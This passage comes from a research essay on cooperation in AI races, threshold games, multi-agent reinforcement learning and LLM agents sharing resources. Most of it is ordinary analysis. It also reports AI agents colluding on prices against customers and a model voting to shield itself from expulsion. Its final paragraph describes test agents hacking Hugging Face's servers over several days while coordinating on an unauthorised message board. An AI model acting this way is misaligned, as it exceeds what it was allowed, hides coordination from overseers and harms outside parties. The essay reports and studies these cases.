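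This creates a bargaining problem over shares as well as a free-riding problem. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software controlled the first three rounds, making three players give the maximum and the other three give nothing. When the players took over, the three who had given nothing still gave much less than the others. Groups did better when players could announce how much they intended to give.

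Developers that raced early could hold out in the same way when negotiating a limit on AI.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Unlike players in the original game, who know exactly how much is enough to prevent disaster, AI developers don't know how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that groups could cope with uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

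Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty would cause that collapse. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the experiment, groups of ten played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1.00 each for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

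If everyone buys all the cheap chips, the pool has 100, so the group must also buy 50 expensive ones to reach a threshold of 150. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of that range. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, one more chip lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. That is worth €0.75 to the player who buys it, plus the usual €0.05, so the player spends €1.00 to gain €0.80.

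| Where the threshold could lie | What one more expensive chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target, otherwise €0.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16. With a wider range, each player does better by not buying, although the group would gain if they did. Even with a range of 100 to 200, one chip is worth €0.20 to each of ten players, or €2.00 in total. Enough uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a social dilemma, and the results changed where this calculation predicts. Each range was tested with only ten groups, so the success rates are rough estimates.

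This is a problem for any agreement that relies on developers stopping at a known danger point. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace themselves because both know where the safety threshold is. If companies knew only roughly where the danger began, each could tell itself that one more model would probably be fine.

Better tests of AI systems could narrow that uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues tried narrowing uncertainty in an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. They used a ten-round game like Milinski and colleagues', with a $120 target. If a group failed, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. In three versions, the players knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a more precise range.

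| What players knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The difference between 70 and 30 percent wasn't statistically significant, again because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after the precise warning, only 20 percent of groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, which required an average of $22 per player.

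This suggests that a test showing an AI system is "somewhere near" a dangerous capability may do little to slow a race. A much more precise test might help, but only if developers believed it. Everyone in the experiment received the same warning from a source that had no reason to mislead them, whereas a company may suspect that a rival, or an evaluator who favours slower development, is exaggerating the danger.

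### Bargaining when power is about to shift

The political scientist Dustin Tingley tested the commitment problem in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and further rounds were more likely for some than for others. A longer future helps people cooperate in many social dilemmas, but the theory of commitment problems predicts that it makes conflict more likely when bargaining strength is changing. Tingley's participants did reach more wasteful outcomes when further rounds were more likely.

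The two-period model of preventive war shows why, since a state that cares more about the future has more to lose from being weak later. In the earlier example, the state whose chance of winning was about to fall to 0.1 attacked because tomorrow's prize counted for 0.9 times as much as today's. If tomorrow's prize counted for only half as much, attacking would be worth 0.95 and waiting could be worth as much as 1, so a rival that conceded enough could prevent the attack.

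Tingley's result supports the logic of preventive war, but not any particular estimate of how likely such a war is. Participants in a laboratory risk some of their earnings, while leaders considering an attack on a rival's data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, which could make them far more cautious. Leaders would also have to judge for themselves whether AI was about to shift the balance of power.

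### From participants to companies and states

The three designs isolate different parts of an AI race, and the four questions have different answers for each.

| | Race game | Collective-risk game | Bargaining with shifting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Yes. Only one player can win the whole prize | No. Avoiding the loss protects everyone in the group | Yes. The players divide a resource |
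| Can anyone exclude users? | Yes. The loser gets none of the prize | No | Yes, while a division holds |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes, but mainly by improving the rival's odds of the prize | Yes. Each contribution makes the loss less likely for everyone | A concession gives the other side what it costs |
| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A ban on Unsafe moves leaves both better off at 60 and 90 percent | A rule requiring equal contributions cures it | A quarrel over power |

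None of these experiments closely resembles a race between companies or governments. Two strangers racing for £2 finish in a few minutes, and they can't talk to each other, hide their progress or lobby for a rule. Companies have more time to think, but they also answer to investors who may punish them for slowing down. Some experiments last longer, such as those in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, which ran for 28 days with one round a day, but they also used small groups and small sums. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited most of their participants through an online service in a few countries, and 44 percent were from South Africa.

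Experiments are better at showing which changes to the rules affect behaviour. The finding that uncertainty about a threshold can undo cooperation is fairly robust, because several experiments with different rules agree and a simple calculation explains it. The finding that players copy Unsafe moves comes from a single exploratory analysis, but it fits a large body of research on repeated games, in which people often treat others as others have treated them.

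The AI race that most worries researchers has both a prize for the winner and a disaster that hits everyone, but neither the race game nor the collective-risk game includes both. Making the setback hit both players in the race game wouldn't be enough, because a player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival expects to earn only about 5 and so has little to lose. The loser would need something substantial to protect, such as the €40 that Milinski and colleagues gave each player at the start. Researchers could then vary the size of the prize and the share of the loss that falls on the rival, and measure how much each adds to the danger.

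## Cooperation among learning agents in commons games, and whether it transfers to developers

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study agents that start without the habits about fairness and risk that people bring to experiments. They put several agents into one simulated environment, reward each for its own success, and watch what the group learns to do. Selfish learners tend to ruin a shared resource, and researchers can then change one rule at a time to see what preserves it. The results matter for AI races only if developers have something that can serve the same purpose as the rule that worked.

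### Apples and beams

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave these games their basic form in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In a payoff table, a player cooperates or defects in a single move, but in a sequential social dilemma an agent takes many small steps around a grid, and cooperation is a property of its whole pattern of behaviour, or policy. To find the payoffs, researchers pair peaceful and aggressive policies and record the average earnings as R, P, S and T. Leibo and colleagues count assurance games as social dilemmas, as Clifton does.

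Each agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. It updates that estimate by the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future rewards. Suppose an agent values a step forward at 5, the step earns it an apple worth 1, and its best option from there is worth 6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate rises to about 5.19. Nothing in the rule refers to other agents. Each one treats its rivals as part of the scenery.

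In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no points directly. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were slow to reappear or when removed agents stayed out for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

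Agents that gave more weight to the future also fired more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Tingley's human participants showed a similar pattern when bargaining strength was shifting. Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two hunters earn more by catching prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative. More capable agents therefore get better at whichever behaviour is harder to learn and worth learning, whether that is aggression or cooperation.

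Gathering is a contest more than a commons, because apples return equally fast however many the agents pick.

### Depletion, then exclusion

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues modeled a resource that agents can destroy, because an apple regrows only if other apples are nearby.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
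|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

In the game, apples regrow ten times more slowly in a patch of two than in a patch of five, and an empty patch stays empty until the game resets. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of agents went through three phases.

For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting. They stripped the orchard about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, because the agents had learned to shoot one another. A hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were picking at any time and the apples could regrow. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled shooting,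 the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

The beam also let agents create private property. When only one of twelve agents could fire it, that agent guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all could fire, inequality was greater on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, since the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples. On one map, where one region was richer than the others, no other agent ever caught up with the one that held it.

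The two games give different answers to the last question of the four-question test.

| | Gathering | Harvest game |
|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone exclude users? | Only while the beam keeps a rival out | Hard in the open, easier behind walls |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes. Holding fire leaves the rival free to collect | Yes. Every apple left standing speeds regrowth for all |
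| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A ban on the beam cures it | A harvest limit cures it, but a ban on the beam makes it worse |

Agents preserved the orchard by using a beam to exclude one another, but this had a serious drawback. Each agent earned more by firing, whatever the others did, yet the group earned most when seven agents did not fire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a race with fewer firms was safer, but firing a beam at rivals is a crude way to reduce their number.

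Later researchers have mostly looked for better methods than shooting. They have built variants of the harvest game, compared ways of changing the agents' rewards or the rules, and recently put language models in similar situations.

### Aversion to unequal rewards

A single prisoner's dilemma can show how most of the mechanisms work. Each of two players can give up 1 point to give the other 2. Compared with mutual defection, both players gain 1 point if they both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2.

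Researchers can make an agent dislike unequal outcomes by replacing its reward, r, with

u = r − α·max(r′ − r, 0) − β·max(r − r′, 0)

where r′ is the other player's reward, α measures envy and β measures guilt. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate.) The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to describe people, and researchers later gave it to learning agents.

A lone defector ends up 3 ahead, so guilt reduces its reward to 2 − 3β. If β, the weight on guilt, is above one third, this is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. With β at 0.5 and no envy, a player should cooperate if the other is more than two thirds likely to do so. Envy reduces a lone cooperator's reward for being 3 behind. If α, the weight on envy, is also 0.5, the required probability rises to five sixths.

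Choosing such weights by hand is awkward. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, infer the reward instead. They disrupt a small harvest game and score each run on how much the agents eat, how many apples remain, how equally the agents share and how long they go hungry. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four measures, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 average 0.81, but their harmonic mean is 0.57. They then learn a reward that ranks the runs in the same order. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their individual one exhausted the apples less often and coped better with disruption. The main tests used only two agents and sixteen apples.

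### Shaping an opponent's learning

An agent can also take its opponent's learning into account. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy x to raise its own payoff, V(x, y), and treats the opponent's policy y as fixed. A shaping agent instead raises V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the opponent's next learning step.

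Suppose A responds to B's cooperation by cooperating with probability x and never cooperates otherwise, while B cooperates with probability y. Over many rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, A earns an average of 2y − xy per round and B earns 2xy − y. If A ignores B's learning, it treats y as fixed and lowers x, because cooperating reduces its own payoff. Once x is below one half, B lowers y, and both end up defecting.

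Now suppose A anticipates that B will change y by η(2x − 1), where η is B's learning speed. With x and y both at 0.5, raising x changes A's payoff at a rate of 3η − 0.5. Repaying B therefore benefits A if η is above one sixth, because the gain from B's response then exceeds A's direct loss.

But shaping can produce cooperation on very lopsided terms. B keeps cooperating as long as A repays slightly more than half the time. At that rate, A earns almost 1.5 a round and B almost nothing, compared with 1 each if A always repays.

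### Paying and punishing peers

Players can also change one another's rewards. If player i receives payments g and fines f, and spends k on paying and fining others, its reward changes from r to r + g − f − k. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a fine above 1 for defecting or a payment above 1 for cooperating makes cooperation the better choice.

The beam in Perolat and colleagues' game works as a fine, since an agent hit by it loses 25 steps of picking. The agent that fires loses only the time it takes to aim. In the human experiments that inspired the game, players paid a fee to fine someone else. Everyone benefits from such fines, so each player would like others to pay for them, which creates a second free-riding problem in addition to the one the fines were meant to solve.

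The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players in the prisoner's dilemma still won't cooperate when they can only make binding promises of payment separately. They need an agreement that both accept.

### Contracts and mediators

Suppose both players sign a binding contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator t. A lone defector now gets 2 − t and a lone cooperator gets t − 1. If t is above 1, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

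A mediator can support cooperation without payments. Players may let this third party decide for them under a plan it has announced in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than deciding for oneself. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 1, while refusing yields at most 0 because the mediator then defects for the other player. If the other player refuses, the mediator defects for the one who delegated, which is the best reply.

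### A planner that allocates the resource

An outside planner can also decide who gets how much. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. Four players share a pool of up to 200 coins. In each round a planner hands out coins from the pool, each player chooses how many to return, and each returned coin adds 1.4 coins to the pool. To keep the pool steady, players must return about 71 percent of what they get.

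Koster and colleagues' simple rules give player i

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

where R is the pool and w runs from 0 (shares proportional to what each player returned) to 1 (equal shares). Equal shares invite free-riding. If a full pool gives each player 50 and everyone else returns 71 percent, a player who returns nothing keeps an extra 36 coins at once. The pool falls to 150. If everyone returns 71 percent from then on, the free-rider loses only about 3.6 coins a round, so ten more rounds must pass before the theft stops paying. Proportional shares remove that temptation, but a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing ever again.

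Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people playing under such rules, then trained a planner on these simulated players to maximise their total earnings. New groups of people played under each rule for 40 rounds.

| Rule | Games that lasted | Games that lasted with all four players active | Inequality (0 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
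| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Players' total earnings under the planner were about 150 percent higher than under proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. Inequality was low under the other two rules mostly because everyone was poor. When a player returned too little, the planner usually excluded that player for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

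Koster and colleagues condensed this into a simple rule, w = (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool and w is the weight on equal rather than proportional shares. At a pool of 180, w is about 0.1, so shares are nearly proportional. The two are weighted evenly only when the pool reaches about 194. In one comparison, players earned about as much under this rule as under the planner. In another, they earned slightly less than under a retrained planner, but their earnings were more equal, and they said they would rather play under the rule again.

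*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) tests a trained planner on fifty simulated individuals in a network. Each individual shares small pools with its neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost zero. Proportional shares kept it at about half, with inequality of 0.65. In runs of 200 steps, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent and cut inequality to about 0.3.

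All eight training runs of this planner failed when it had no hand-written rules to imitate, while seven of eight succeeded when it could begin by copying three such rules, including one based on Koster and colleagues'. On unfamiliar networks over 20,000 steps, cooperation declined under the trained planner on some of the four kinds of network, but a simpler rule that Oin and colleagues extracted from it sustained cooperation on all four. This rule depends on how many neighbours each pool serves, protecting poorly connected members and sharing more evenly around the best-connected ones.

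### Which mechanisms work on language models

Agents built for one mechanism can't easily play under another, so these results are hard to compare. But language models can read any set of rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six model versions from 2024 and 2025 to compare several mechanisms across four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma above. They told each model to maximise its own points. Scores are scaled so that 0 is what players earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate.

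| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a short record of each | 0.32 | Not tested |
| New partners, with a longer record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

"Selection" means a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever model earns more. It removes the remaining cooperators unless there is a mechanism, in which case it removes the models that misplay.

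Surprisingly, models scored lower when they saw a longer record of past behaviour. That record also covered how a partner's own past partners had behaved towards others, which should have let models tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. Models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

These are one-shot games with an added mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues leave games like the harvest game for later work. But the ranking makes sense, because with the mechanisms that did best, players agree once and the mechanism then enforces the result.

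### What would do the same job in a developer race?

| In the games | Nearest equivalent for developers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see one another act | Product releases, outside evaluations | Unreleased models stay hidden |
| Thousands of rounds | Successive generations of models | Few rounds, and no reset after a catastrophe |
| A reward that counts others' results | Merged projects, a shared prize | No one can set a company's goals from outside |
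| Fines and payments between peers | Boycotts, withheld cooperation, side payments | Each firm would rather others bore the cost |
| A planner who hands out the resource | An authority that allocates computing power | Firms with their own data centres don't need it |
| A mediator | A body that applies a limit once all leading firms join | One firm that stays out can block it |
| A program that enforces contracts | Courts | None stands above rival states |

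Learning to cooperate by trial and error transfers worst to developers. Perolat and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons without advanced reasoning. But their agents kept stripping the orchard for about 600 games before matters improved, and each new game began with a full orchard. Developers could learn this way from small accidents, but not from a catastrophe that ends the race. Foresight transfers better because it can produce cooperation without a collapse first. The models in CoopEval often cooperated because they could work out what their partner would do next. Developers can do the same if they can see one another's conduct soon enough, which is the condition Fudenberg and Koh found for pacing.

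Contracts and ownership can change a company's payoffs, even though nobody can rewrite its reward function. Lower enmity made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a shared prize had a similar effect in Tan's. A large developer could shape its rivals' behavior by publicly tying its own speed to theirs, although, judging by the arithmetic above, it might set terms that suit itself.

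The planner would be hard to transfer to AI developers. It counted every coin that each player returned, whereas safety research is hard to measure and easy to fake with paperwork. Koster and colleagues' full dataset covered almost 5,000 people, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to learn from. Their simpler finding about penalties transfers more easily. A short suspension with a way back kept more contributors in the game than permanent exclusion did, and a developer that permanently loses access has little reason to do safety work.

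The mediator suits developers who, like Hassabis and Amodei, say they would slow down only together. A limit that takes effect only when every leading developer has joined would let them sign without risk of slowing alone. In the game, though, the mediator makes the players' moves, so a real one would need the power to stop a training run. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that, under all such mechanisms, agents who cooperate with one another may be colluding against everyone else. For example, an agreement between AI companies to slow down could also keep prices high.

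### Private information, rival agreements and elimination

Researchers linked to the Center on Long-Term Risk object that these games leave out much of what makes conflict hard to avoid. Julian Stastny and colleagues, including Clifton, argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that the games researchers usually study have one obvious cooperative outcome. A bargaining problem has several, and the players prefer different ones.

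In the earlier example of a speed limit with unequal terms, suppose that either state could get the better share. If each state punishes any terms but its own as defection, two perfectly reciprocal players will race forever, although both would prefer either deal to racing. The same problem arises in CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Mechanisms that repeat the game need enough repetition for this to hold. The proof doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56.

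CoopEval also leaves out private information, since all its players know the payoffs. If a developer's true gain from racing were 3 and its rivals believed it was 1, they might agree on a penalty of 1.5, which would be too small to deter that developer.

An agent in the harvest game also cannot remove a rival permanently, because the rival returns after 25 steps. In CoopEval's repeated games, each round has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 5 on average to each player. A player that defects gets 2 and then nothing once the other retaliates, so the threat of retaliation deters defection. But if defecting also removed the rival and left the winner with 1.5 in each later round, it would be worth 8. Reciprocity no longer sustains cooperation once the winner would get more than 0.75 in each later round.

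A defender of these games can reply that enforcement and allocation still matter when the parties are bargaining. Fearon argued in 1998 that even states that dispute the terms of a limit need some way to hold one another to it. Some mechanisms also help choose the terms. In CoopEval, players propose and vote on contracts, and a random draw breaks ties, much like the lottery Clifton suggested for indivisible prizes. Koster and colleagues' simple rule sets shares by a formula that players know in advance, so they have less to bargain over.

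I think the reply works for companies under one legal system, where the stakes are profits and a court can collect the penalty. It is much weaker for states that fear being overpowered, because all these results rely on an enforcer that no player can defy. A model that signs a contract in CoopEval can't refuse to pay, and a player in Koster and colleagues' game can't seize the pool. The experiments show what such an enforcer could achieve, but not how rivals could create one or keep it once one of them is strong enough to ignore it.

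## AI agents competing for compute, money and energy

The agents in the harvest games began with no knowledge of orchards or of one another, and they ruined the resource hundreds of times before they learned to protect it. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text that includes many discussions of fisheries, treaties and fairness, and they can talk about a problem and agree on a rule before they damage the resource. People increasingly use them as agents that spend money and run software with little supervision, so researchers have begun to test whether groups of them can share a resource.

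### Five fishers and a lake

Much of this work starts from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

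If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If each takes 12, the lake drops to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. Each ends up with 32 tons.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
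| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Without the monthly discussion, the better models overused the resource by 22 percent more. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. The most useful change was a note in each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. Groups with this note lasted four months longer on average.

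The note didn't change anyone's payoffs, so an agent that understood the game and chose to free-ride had little reason to respond to it. Much of the overfishing was probably miscalculation. Piatti and colleagues also found that when models had to choose a catch without discussion, they chose a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. But the note may also have helped the agents settle on the same limit.

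*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced these results, including the advantage of larger models. Models can also correct one another. Curvo and colleagues, in their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), put one GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four copies of DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. The others asked it why, and the group agreed on a limit of 10.

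### Draining a shared reserve

Newer models still fail to share resources well when they can't talk to each other. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve. Each agent acts for an electricity customer who has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and uses 10 kWh at night, 3 kWh of which the agent can switch off. Even if an agent saves the whole surplus in its own battery, it needs 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve to meet the full demand, or 11 kWh for all four agents.

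The reserve holds up to K = 60 kWh and starts with S = 30. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K)

plus anything the agents contribute. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. At the lowest refill rate in the study, r = 0.611, the most it can gain in a day is 0.611 × 30 × ½ = 9.17 kWh, which is less than the 11 the agents want.

The table shows what happens if all four agents draw their full 2.75 kWh every night. It leaves out wear on the reserve and the small initial charge in the agents' batteries.

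| Round | Reserve at the start | Gain by day | Drawn at night | Reserve at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 19.7 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3 (all that is left) | 0 |

The decline speeds up because a smaller reserve gains less. The agents could have prevented it by each switching off about 0.46 kWh a night, which would have cut their total draw to 9.17 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count a unit of demand switched off as half as costly as a unit bought from the grid. On that scale, switching off this much costs each agent about 5.5 over 24 rounds. Emptying the reserve costs each agent at least 20, because from round 11 every agent is 2.75 kWh short each night.

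The agents were prompted to keep their own electricity supply going and told that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including themselves. The next table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest.

| Model | Demand equals the largest daily gain | Demand 10% higher | Demand 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 13% | 39% |
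| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 36% | 58% |

In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. When the models could reason for longer, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46 to 10 percent, but the other two models didn't improve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal players would do. Players who cared only about their own supply would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before. At 90 percent, they would drain it about as badly as Grok did. A single planner acting for all four players would preserve it even at 90 percent. Free-riding therefore explains the depletion only if the players are impatient. The experiment can't show whether the models were impatient or failed to work out how the reserve refills. The calculation allowed only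 a limited set of strategies, so the boundary between 90 and 95 percent is approximate.

### Hundreds of agents

Many more than four or five assistants might use one online service. To avoid the cost of querying a model every round, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked the model for a complete strategy in words, which the same model then turned into a program. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and attitude (favouring the group or selfish). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini.

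The programs played three games for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 or puts it into a pot that doubles and is split equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half of the players contribute 1. In the common-pool game, a player takes either a modest or a double share of a stock that regrows. Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

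Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. In the table, welfare ranges from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best).

| Game | Users favouring the group, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users favouring the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
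| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes how much a player loses by cooperating. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators.

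In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated often enough to keep welfare fairly high, while a group of GPT's selfish strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. But training a model to cooperate wouldn't solve the problem if users can switch to a more aggressive one. The simulation probably overstates how fast they would switch, since it ignores habit, brand loyalty, and the effort and expense of changing.

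### Imitating, voting and making laws

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), imitation also did little to preserve the resource. The agents weren't told how catches translated into later payoffs. They chose how hard to fish and ate a fixed amount each round. They also saw how their peers were doing, voted on a shared rule in plain language, and could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

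In tests of three models, Gupta and colleagues removed agents' ability to see and imitate their peers, their ability to vote, or both. Groups with neither ability lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only watch and imitate lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Groups with selfish starting beliefs that could only vote lasted 38. Some agents with altruistic starting beliefs were too cautious and caught so little when fish were plentiful that they starved.

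In that study, a vote produced only a sentence, which the agents could ignore. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents on a GovSim lake write laws as short programs. Software tested each proposed law, the agents voted on it, and the program enforced it if it passed. The laws could limit catches, fine members, redistribute savings or expel someone. Each agent needed 7 fish a round (35 for the group) and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm ran the simulation with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral.

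| Lake | Largest sustainable catch | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain on the plentiful lake is encouraging but uncertain, because it loses statistical significance when Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. Laws hardly helped on the other lakes.

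The smallest lake can feed four agents but not five, so even with a catch limit, someone has to leave or the group needs food from elsewhere. Agents often proposed expelling a named member, but only 1.6 percent of those proposals passed. Agents also voted to protect themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion laws it had proposed 85 percent of the time when the law removed another agent, but only 3 percent of the time when it removed Qwen.

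This is a bargaining problem inside a commons problem. Everyone would gain from a smaller group, but each agent wants someone else to leave, and the one who leaves can't be compensated. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 fish, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 a round for the whole game, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Longer reasoning raised the share by the same amount, but the agents removed members in every successful run. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the share only to 15 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

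### When agents cooperate against outsiders

These experiments treat cooperation as the goal, but some evidence already supports Tewolde and colleagues' warning about collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language models running simulated businesses settled on high prices or divided the market between them without being told to. A price war is a social dilemma for sellers, and the models solved it by cooperating in ways that hurt their customers.

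In the most serious known case of cooperation among agents, a group that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

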